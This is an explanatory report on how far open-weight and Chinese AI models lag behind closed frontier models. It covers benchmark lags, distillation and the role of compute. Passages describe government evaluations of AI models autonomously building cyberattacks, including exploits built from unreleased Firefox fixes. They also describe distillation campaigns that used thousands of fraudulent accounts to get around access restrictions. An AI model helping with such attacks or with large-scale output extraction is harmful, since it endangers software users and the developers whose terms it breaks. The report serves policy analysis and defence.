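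Some of the longest lags are on the WeirdML benchmark. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and 11 months later no open-weight model had matched it on WeirdML, although DeepSeek's R1 had appeared to do so within about four months on several other tests. The leading closed models also kept improving. Ihle later scored GPT-5.3 at 79.3% on WeirdML, compared with about 43% for models comparable to o1.

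The newsletter Interconnects finds that open-weight models do surprisingly well on many obscure tests, though users notice that the models are less reliable in long sessions. It treats WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI, as exceptions. A lag of a year is therefore probably typical only of unfamiliar problems. Businesses do have such problems, so a buyer should test a model on its own work before relying on a published average.

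### Why nobody can measure today's gap

Researchers can see how many points ahead the leader is today, but they learn how many months a lead lasted only when a follower reaches the same level. R1 matched o1-preview in January 2025, so o1-preview had led for about four months on those tests. Nobody could yet say how long the newer closed models would stay ahead of R1's successors.

In July 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short security tasks as the best closed models from February. AISI also tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model kept up with February's Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. On average,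 it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a similar range of four to eight months for AI in general, based on other organisations' data. But in April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in security skills that AISI had ever seen. No open-weight model AISI had tested by July matched them, and AISI did not predict when one would.

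Open-weight models caught up within months. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, September 2026) found that GLM-5.3 was also good at building complete attacks without human help, which Mythos Preview had been the first model to do. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI has since reported similar progress. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, so the lag was about four months, or five if measured to November, when Moonshot published the weights.

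AISI judges that the gap has broadly held. This supports Abiri's view that copying wears down a lead, because even an unusually large advance did not give the leaders noticeably more time. The months of lead time were still useful. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

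A new closed model can also widen the gap again soon after a follower has narrowed it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index in October. Anthropic then released Claude Fable 5.2. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models on the same index, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI use different scales, so the gaps they report can't be compared directly.

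### Open-weight models and Chinese models

News reports often treat the lag of open-weight models as China's lag behind the United States. The two are similar now because the best open-weight models are Chinese and China's closed models haven't been clearly better. For example, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 149.1 on Epoch AI's index in spring 2026, and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 three weeks later. But in early 2024, Chinese open-weight models were further behind than open-weight models in general.

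A gap between open and closed models doesn't always mean that one company is behind another, because a company also chooses which models to open. OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8, on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5, which scored 150, two days later. American companies can be followers too. EconoTimes reports that Amazon's Ergo took 177 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a measure called the Progress Index.

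The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the US frontier on tests covering several fields. It was still the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

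Other tests of the same model give very different lags:

| Tests | Result for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | Level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short security tasks (AISI) | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's set of tests (NIST) | Behind the American frontier | About 8 months |

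CAISI's estimate of the lag is the longest, probably more because of the choice of tests than because of national bias. DeepSeek V4 Pro is much closer to the leaders on a public index and on short tasks than on a task that takes many steps. An American agency might be expected to favour American models, but this is unlikely to be the main explanation because the British test of a long attack gives a lag nearly as long.

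CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. One of the tests, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness into a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). On Epoch AI's general index, Kimi K3 was only about four months behind. A country can therefore be close to the frontier overall but far behind in a skill that matters to its rival's armed forces.

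### Models that nobody outside has tested

Most of these figures compare publicly available models, but a company's own researchers may already have better ones. Epoch AI notes that leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so its estimates of the gap may be too low. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower four months behind the released version is seven months behind the company's researchers.

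Some of these delays are known. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026 and to everyone else on 13 October. Followers have delays too. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October but didn't publish its weights until 4 November. Chinese developers may also be working with better models than they have released. The gap between the laboratories' internal models could therefore be longer or shorter than the gap between their public ones, though the limited release of Mythos Preview shows that a leader can have a strong reason to wait.

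### How months turn into points

The lag in months and the gap in points are connected by the speed of the frontier:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in years

If a follower is 8 points and four months behind the frontier, the frontier has been advancing at 24 points a year. If progress then doubles to 48 points a year and the follower still takes four months to copy the frontier, the gap grows to 16 points. To stay within 8 points, the follower would have to cut its lag to two months.

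The rate of 24 points a year is much higher than the 14 points a year at which record scores have risen since the first reasoning models. Most of the difference comes from the generous rule for deciding when a follower has caught up, which shortens the lag in months but not the gap in points. With the stricter lag of six months, a gap of 8 points corresponds to 16 points a year, close to the measured 14. Doubling the rate from 16 to 32 points a year would also produce a gap of 16 points if the follower stayed six months behind.

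Progress may already have sped up by about this much. Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5 in June 2026, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The gain is 11.5 points in about five months, or roughly 28 points a year. This comparison is rough, because Epoch AI revises its scores and a single strong model can make progress over a short period look fast. But Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart also say the new score is above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

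At 28 points a year, a four-month lag is a gap of more than 9 points, twice the gap at the earlier pace. The capability gap may therefore be growing even though AISI found that the lag has held steady. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, proposes using it to detect this kind of acceleration, but one record is not enough to tell a lasting change from a temporary one.

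A follower keeps gaining abilities even when it is falling further behind, and some of those abilities matter however far ahead the leader is. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox browser. They gave it security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and it worked backwards from the fixes to build functioning attacks on six versions, for about $1,000 each. The existence of a better model does not protect people whose browsers lack the fixes.

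## How AI models are copied

A developer can stay only months behind the leaders by obtaining a finished model, training its own model to imitate one, or working out how a rival built one. A finished model is useful immediately, but its new owner learns little from it about building the next one. Know-how stays useful for longer, but turning it into a model takes months.

### Published research and rediscovery

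Know-how spreads most easily through published research. DeepSeek, for example, has described a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while it runs and a simpler form of reinforcement learning, and any rival can use both. But a paper rarely includes the training data or the failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs. These developers could skip most of those experiments if papers gave complete instructions.

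Publishing research helps the leaders as well as the followers, since the leaders read the followers' papers. Some methods save more computing power in larger training runs, so they are most useful to the companies with the most chips.

Developers can learn from a rival's success even when the rival explains very little, because it shows that an approach is worth funding. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, several other developers built their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about a tenth of the computing power of OpenAI's o1, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

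A company can't stop rivals from learning this way unless it hides the product as well as the method. It still keeps a lead for some time, because a rival has to train a new model. If training takes three months, a rival that understood everything on the day of release would still be three months behind, so training time alone could account for most of a four-month lag.

### Staff who change employer

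Researchers who move to a rival know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a failing training run. The rival can use this knowledge as soon as they start work but doesn't get their old employer's chips or data.

Hiring AI researchers is expensive. According to Epoch AI, junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, while junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for price differences. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there, so hiring probably helps the American leaders more than their Chinese followers. When someone leaves OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI's lead may shrink, but the knowledge stays within the small group of companies at the frontier.

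### Open-weight releases and stolen files

An open-weight release gives everyone the whole model on the same day. Recipients pay only for the chips to run it, and can train it further for their own purposes. The released file doesn't contain the training data or instructions for building a better model.

American companies such as Airbnb use this channel, and *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American AI developers do too. But a model's owner can close it at any time. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued for open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next models closed at first and offer open versions "eventually".

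Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have a copy of the model, possibly before its release. The cost of a theft depends on how well the owner protects the weights, but it could easily be less than the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. The thief would still need chips and skilled researchers. *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures* (2026) treats theft as a separate threat from imitation, because making a model's answers harder to learn from does not make its weights harder to steal.

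### How distillation works

Distillation originally meant training a "student" model to match a "teacher" model's probabilities. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of France is", a teacher might give "Paris" 95% and divide the rest among thousands of other tokens. Ordinary training shows the student only the token that came next in the text, while distillation also shows it the teacher's probabilities for the alternatives.

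Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, combine the two kinds of training in one equation:

L = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_teacher

L_text measures how badly the student predicts the real text, and L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Training minimizes the total, L. If α is 0, the student learns only from the text, and if α is 1, it learns only from the teacher.

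Companies that sell access to closed models don't reveal enough of these probabilities for a rival to use this method, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. Rivals instead collect the teacher's written answers, throw out the bad ones, and train the student to predict the remaining answers token by token.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from November 2024 in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

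Public collections of such examples have grown quickly. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 7*, Stanford University's Alpaca collection from 2023 has about 10 million tokens, and OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, has about 10 billion.

A student model can learn much more when it is trained on the teacher's reasoning as well as its answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested this with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the student got 0.76% right before training and 3.43% after training on questions and answers alone. After training on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models, it got 52% to 55%. The gain was far smaller on the harder MATH problems, where the student got 11% with answers alone and 12% to 16% with reasoning. The student's score of below 1% on GSM8K before training suggests that it could barely set out an answer,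 so part of the gain there may come from learning the format.

A student can also learn things that its teacher's owner never meant to share. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) points out that a teacher may repeat parts of its training data, and these can then end up in the student's. Such data may have taken a lot of money and time to collect.

### Why distillation is cheaper than original training

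Distillation is cost-effective for a follower mainly because someone else has paid for the research and training that produced the teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) finds that distillation beats ordinary pre-training, up to a certain amount of computing power, if a teacher already exists or will train many students. If a developer has to train a teacher for just one student, ordinary pre-training is the better choice.

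The answers themselves cost little by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1 million at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. MiniMax would still have to pay for its own chips, staff and training runs, but it would avoid much of the cost of creating good training examples.

Paying people to write the examples is slower and more expensive. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that American developers spend billions of dollars on companies that hire experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, which he describes as distilling from humans. His employer, Zyphra, prefers to use models because they are far cheaper and give much of the same quality.

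The saving in computing power from distillation is less certain. Epoch AI finds that models distilled from R1 needed several times less pre-training to reach a given score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and over a hundred times less on some mathematics problems. Savings on a single test exaggerate the benefit for a general model, so Epoch AI roughly estimates a severalfold saving for broad ability.

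### Whether a student can match or pass its teacher

DeepSeek used R1's answers to train smaller Qwen models, with these results:

| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
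| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student model came close to R1, which has 671 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but only 36% of its score on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. A small copy can look nearly as good as the original on an easier test but fall far short on a harder one.

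A student model can also outperform its teacher. Lu and Liu trained 24 teachers and used each to train the same kind of student, with 1.7 billion parameters. One teacher had less than half as many parameters as the student and was trained on less text. It scored 37.8% on 15 tests, while the student would have scored 40.1% without any teacher. Learning from this teacher still improved the student by 1.3% over ordinary training.

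The strongest teacher, with 8 billion parameters, improved the student by 2.8%, less than the 4.3% improvement from a teacher of the student's own size trained on the same amount of text. These models are tiny by today's standards, and the experiment used the teacher's full probabilities, which a closed model's customers can't see. But *In Good GRACEs* (2025) also finds that a stronger model is not always a better teacher when students learn from written answers.

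Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, also reports in *How distillation is used today* that teams building open models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that smaller models often work better. If this is also true at the frontier, a company that withholds only its best model may slow its rivals less than it hopes.

To surpass a leading model, a student model usually needs reinforcement learning as well as distillation. In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own attempts at problems, so answers from a rival's model can't replace them. Producing those attempts takes most of the computing power at this stage. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that distillation alone does worse than reinforcement learning, even when the student trains only on the teacher's correct answers.

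### The accusation against six Chinese companies

In September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) puts the total at billions of tokens from millions of requests since at least late 2024. The agencies say that the companies got around regional restrictions and broke the terms of use, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the "core" of the companies' strategy.

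Anthropic had already accused three of the six in February. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

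A few examples can't improve a large model much. In Interconnects, Lambert judges DeepSeek's share too small to have a noticeable effect. He estimates that the other two companies obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could make a real difference. By comparison, Olmo 3, an open model he helped build, used 20 billion tokens of such examples.

Some of the agencies' details are hard to reconcile with the models' release dates. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but GPT-5 came out in August 2025, seven months after R1, so it could only have helped with later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect, because Kimi K3 came out so soon afterwards. Moonshot could have added some examples late in training, but it would have had only weeks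 to do so. These problems weaken the case that distillation from the very latest models explains the latest Chinese ones, but they don't refute the general accusation, which also fits Anthropic's records.

Most of what is known about China's response comes from an American official's account of talks in Chengdu in July, before the agencies published their accusation. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for industry, but they do not tell companies to distil American models.

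### How much distillation explains

The same American official said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Both sides can cite DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its models' hidden reasoning, and the American agencies say DeepSeek used distillation to train R1. But Beren notes that DeepSeek also trained a version with reinforcement learning alone, without starting examples of reasoning. That version worked, though it was less efficient and somewhat erratic. DeepSeek could evidently have built a reasoning model without copying another model's reasoning, though perhaps not as quickly or as well.

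Lambert argues that distillation matters less as developers do more reinforcement learning, because the copied examples contribute a smaller share of the final performance. Copied examples are still useful when a developer enters a new field, such as advanced physics, where its own model solves hardly any problems. If he is right, distillation alone can't easily explain why followers have kept up while training methods changed.

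Distillation could still save a follower many months. Epoch AI doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but thinks it could narrow the gap several-fold. Suppose it cuts the computing power a follower needs by two-thirds. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight months, as Goldstein and Salib assume, a follower that lost access to distillation would have to wait about 13 months for better methods to save as much. A setback that serious would support Anthropic's hope for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

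The delay would probably be shorter, because followers could also get examples by distilling open-weight models or hiring Chinese experts. According to Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, the setback would be temporary, worst for independent developers such as Moonshot and milder for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Distillation therefore seems to be an important saving for some Chinese companies, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the core of all six companies' work.

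### What leaders do to slow copying

Secrecy protects methods, but it also prevents outsiders from checking a company's claims. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). To avoid helping other developers, Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't see much of the evidence for them.

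Companies also hide their models' reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show it by default, and Interconnects reports that Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. This deprives users of a way to see how a model reached its answer and academics of research material.

Brief reasoning can also make a model a worse teacher. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers that were both about 59% accurate. The one trained to reason briefly lowered its student's accuracy from 58.96% to 56.88%. A developer can also rewrite the reasoning before showing it, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) finds that students trained on the rewritten reasoning perform worse. Merely telling the teacher to write in obscure technical language had little effect, leaving students within 3% of their normal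 accuracy.

The American agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive. But if a company suspects the wrong customer, an honest user gets a worse answer and may never find out why. Stricter checks on new accounts also burden honest users. Anthropic now asks educational users, security researchers and start-ups for more proof, because distillers often posed as one of these.

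Distillation is not in itself illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic's usage terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models, but such terms are hard to enforce abroad. Anthropic calls unauthorised distillation "systematic industrial espionage" and wants Congress to make clear that it is against the law.

The terms are meant to protect the leading American developers, but they also bind other American companies and can push them towards Chinese models. Thinking Machines, an American developer, pre-trained its Inkling model itself but began fine-tuning it on text from Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that this was legal, whereas the terms for GPT and Claude prohibit using their output in the same way.

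A company can protect a model better by letting only a few trusted customers use it, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives up sales to everyone else. Anthropic has billions of dollars in sales each quarter, so a long delay to all its new models would be very expensive. Interconnects predicts that no leading company will stop selling access to software developers soon.

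## Whether a lead rests on computing power or know-how

Hiding a model's reasoning or choosing its customers protects a lead only if the lead comes from know-how. If the best models are better mainly because their developers trained them with more chips, a rival could learn every method and still be behind until it had the chips. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that computing power explains most of what the best models can do, but Anthropic's chief science officer says better methods have mattered more.

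### The evidence for computing power

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

The study used a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result. The factors were training compute, the model's release period, and its developer. The release period stands in for methods that the whole field had learned by then, and the developer stands in for the "secret sauce" that one company has and others lack. The study attributed the rest to features of the individual model, such as how its developer fine-tuned it.

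A score can't rise above 100%, so the same improvement in a model adds fewer points near the top. To allow for this, the regression predicts the logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + compute + period + developer + remainder

Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a model's score, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

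The compute used for the best models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period, which adds 2.9. Shared improvements in method were worth as much as 7.5 times more compute, which adds 0.7. Mertens and colleagues estimate that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the early part of their data, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in the last part.

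Know-how mattered much more below the frontier. Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Among developers of smaller models, some used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. The compute that a major developer needed to reach a low score of 15% fell 50-fold.

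Some of this know-how may come from other developers' models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so a company looks efficient if it distils a model that someone else paid to train. They rate Microsoft about 60 times as efficient as small developers and DeepSeek only 2.3 times, which is surprising given DeepSeek's reputation for doing a lot with few chips.

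The data end in March 2025, and the main result is based on one test. When the researchers repeated the analysis on difficult mathematics problems, compute still explained about three-quarters of performance at the frontier, but shared methods improved 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold. They also estimated compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of tokens in its training text and then by six, which is accurate for pre-training but leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning.

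### Anthropic's account of 2026

Reinforcement learning became much more important just as these data ended. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training.

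For a leading company, 10²⁶ operations is a modest amount. A data centre with 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do that many in about a week, at the chip speeds assumed in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI*. The same discussion gives a guess of about 10²⁷ for Claude Mythos. Kaplan says such public estimates have usually been too high, though Mythos could be an exception. Anthropic itself once expected its models to grow faster. It told Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet used fewer than 10²⁶ operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025).

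Kaplan's best evidence is about OpenAI's models. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before post-training begins, so a lower loss is better. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on his article, gives these losses along with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
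|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text, yet o3 scored 12 points higher. OpenAI's scores rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with hardly any improvement in pre-training. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text almost equally well, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

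Mertens and colleagues found that compute mattered most for GPT-4.5. The two accounts partly describe different periods, since their data end in March 2025, a month before o3 came out. The accounts also rank models differently. o1, which was already available in 2024, scores above GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index. A study that treated o1 and o3 as the frontier would probably have found a smaller role for pre-training compute, but not necessarily for compute in general, since reinforcement learning is a new method that also uses a lot of compute.

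Anthropic has an interest in how people measure AI progress. Laws in California and New York use 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for strict safety duties, and the company has asked for 10²⁵. A lower threshold would cover more of Anthropic's models and its competitors', so the request isn't an obvious attempt to avoid regulation. Anthropic knows how much compute it used, but the claim that method has "dominated" is harder to check because it depends on how one divides the credit between method and compute.

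### Why it is hard to divide the credit

Estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. One influential study of models from 2012 to 2023 found that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about threefold each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates a fall of about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025.

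MIRI, an AI safety research institute, gets such high figures because it tracks the models that reached each level with the least compute, partly through post-training. Mertens and colleagues measure the average improvement across the field, which was only 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. MIRI's figures are more useful for predicting how soon someone will copy an existing capability with little compute, but less useful for estimating how quickly the best model improves.

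Methods that save more compute in larger training runs make it even harder to divide credit for a lead between computing power and know-how. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method saves about 10% of the compute in a small run but is worth four times the compute in a run 100,000 times larger. A company that adopts the method and enlarges its training run gets a fourfold gain that neither change would have produced alone. An analyst could credit that gain to the method or to the chips that made the method worthwhile.

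Davidson shows how much this can matter with another invented example. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods seem to be worth a little over three times the compute. But if the company tries the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations, they match what the old ones could do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, so at that size they are worth only 2.5 times the compute.

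### Whether experiments reconcile the two accounts

A company needs chips to find better methods as well as to train the final model. Researchers propose many changes, most of which fail, and they have to train smaller models to learn which ones work. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need it to generate training data and run reinforcement learning.

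Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this process that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

rate of progress = constant × labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the research compute without adding any researchers speeds up progress by 37%. Ten times as much compute speeds it up 2.8-fold.

Suppose two companies have equally good researchers and each trains its final model on 10²⁶ operations, but one has ten times as much compute for experiments. That company will find improvements 2.8 times as fast, and its next model will probably be better. Much of the know-how behind that model would come from having more chips, which someone who looked only at the final training runs would miss.

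Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, also assume that investment in compute leads to better methods. In such a model, if a company stops buying chips, its training runs stop growing and its researchers find improvements more slowly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, applies the idea to countries. He argues that America's real advantage over China is its roughly ninefold lead in AI compute, which lets it run more experiments in parallel, rather than its models being a few months ahead. By Greenblatt's formula, nine times the compute would make American research about 2.7 times as fast as Chinese research with the same labour.

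Those calculations depend on an exponent of 0.45 that nobody has measured well. They also assume that one research programme can use all the compute in a country, but competing companies divide it up and use much of it to serve customers.

Because experiments also require chips, both accounts imply that a developer with few chips will struggle to lead for long. Some of the effect that Mertens and colleagues measured may even come from experiments, since companies that can afford the largest training runs can usually afford the most experiments too. But the accounts differ on how followers can catch up. A company that leads because it used more chips in its final training run keeps that advantage until rivals buy as many. If it leads because it found a better method through experiments, a rival can learn the method from a paper or a departing employee without running the experiments. To stay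 ahead, the company then has to find new methods faster than the old ones leak out.

Outsiders can't yet tell how large this advantage is because they rarely know how companies divide their chips between running experiments, training models and serving customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this division, along with the share of research that AI does.

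### How cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Better algorithms and more cost-effective chips help a follower reach a given level of capability, but they also help the leader move beyond it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) call these the access effect and the performance effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. With both improvements, an image classifier that would have cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 could be trained for $5 in 2021.

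Suppose, with invented numbers, that a capability costs $1 billion to train and that the cost falls by three-quarters each year. At first, only a company that can spend $1 billion has it. A company with a budget of $63 million can train it after two years, and a university with $1 million can after five. This spread to developers with smaller budgets is the access effect. After those five years, $1 billion also buys about 1,000 times as much effective compute, so the first company can train a much stronger model. This gain from the same budget is the performance effect.

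The leader stays ahead in this example even though its old model becomes cheap enough for a university. Whether that lead matters depends on what the extra performance is worth. Pilz and colleagues describe tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs could do with more than 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. More compute hardly helps there, so smaller developers catch up. But in a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, even a slightly better system can win most of the rewards. A leader also benefits when a small improvement makes a new kind of task possible, because nobody else can do it for a while.

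Pilz and colleagues assume that every developer's budget stays the same and that all developers get new methods at once. But the largest companies have increased their spending faster than others and keep some methods to themselves, which widens the gap. Pilz and colleagues also assume that developers can use only what they train themselves, whereas a university that can download an open-weight model doesn't have to wait five years until it can train one.

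### Why the gap in loss closes

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that a leader's advantage over a "meek" developer eventually shrinks, even if the leader increases its spending every year and the meek developer's budget never grows.

They start from the way loss falls as compute grows. When a model reads a text, its loss on each token is the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p is 50%, the loss is 0.69, and if p is 90%, the loss is 0.11. The average loss can never reach zero, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write. Researchers have found that it falls towards a floor in a regular way:

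L = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L₀ is the floor, C is effective compute, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.15, ten times as much compute removes only 29% of the loss above the floor. The next tenfold increase removes 29% of what is left, a smaller amount.

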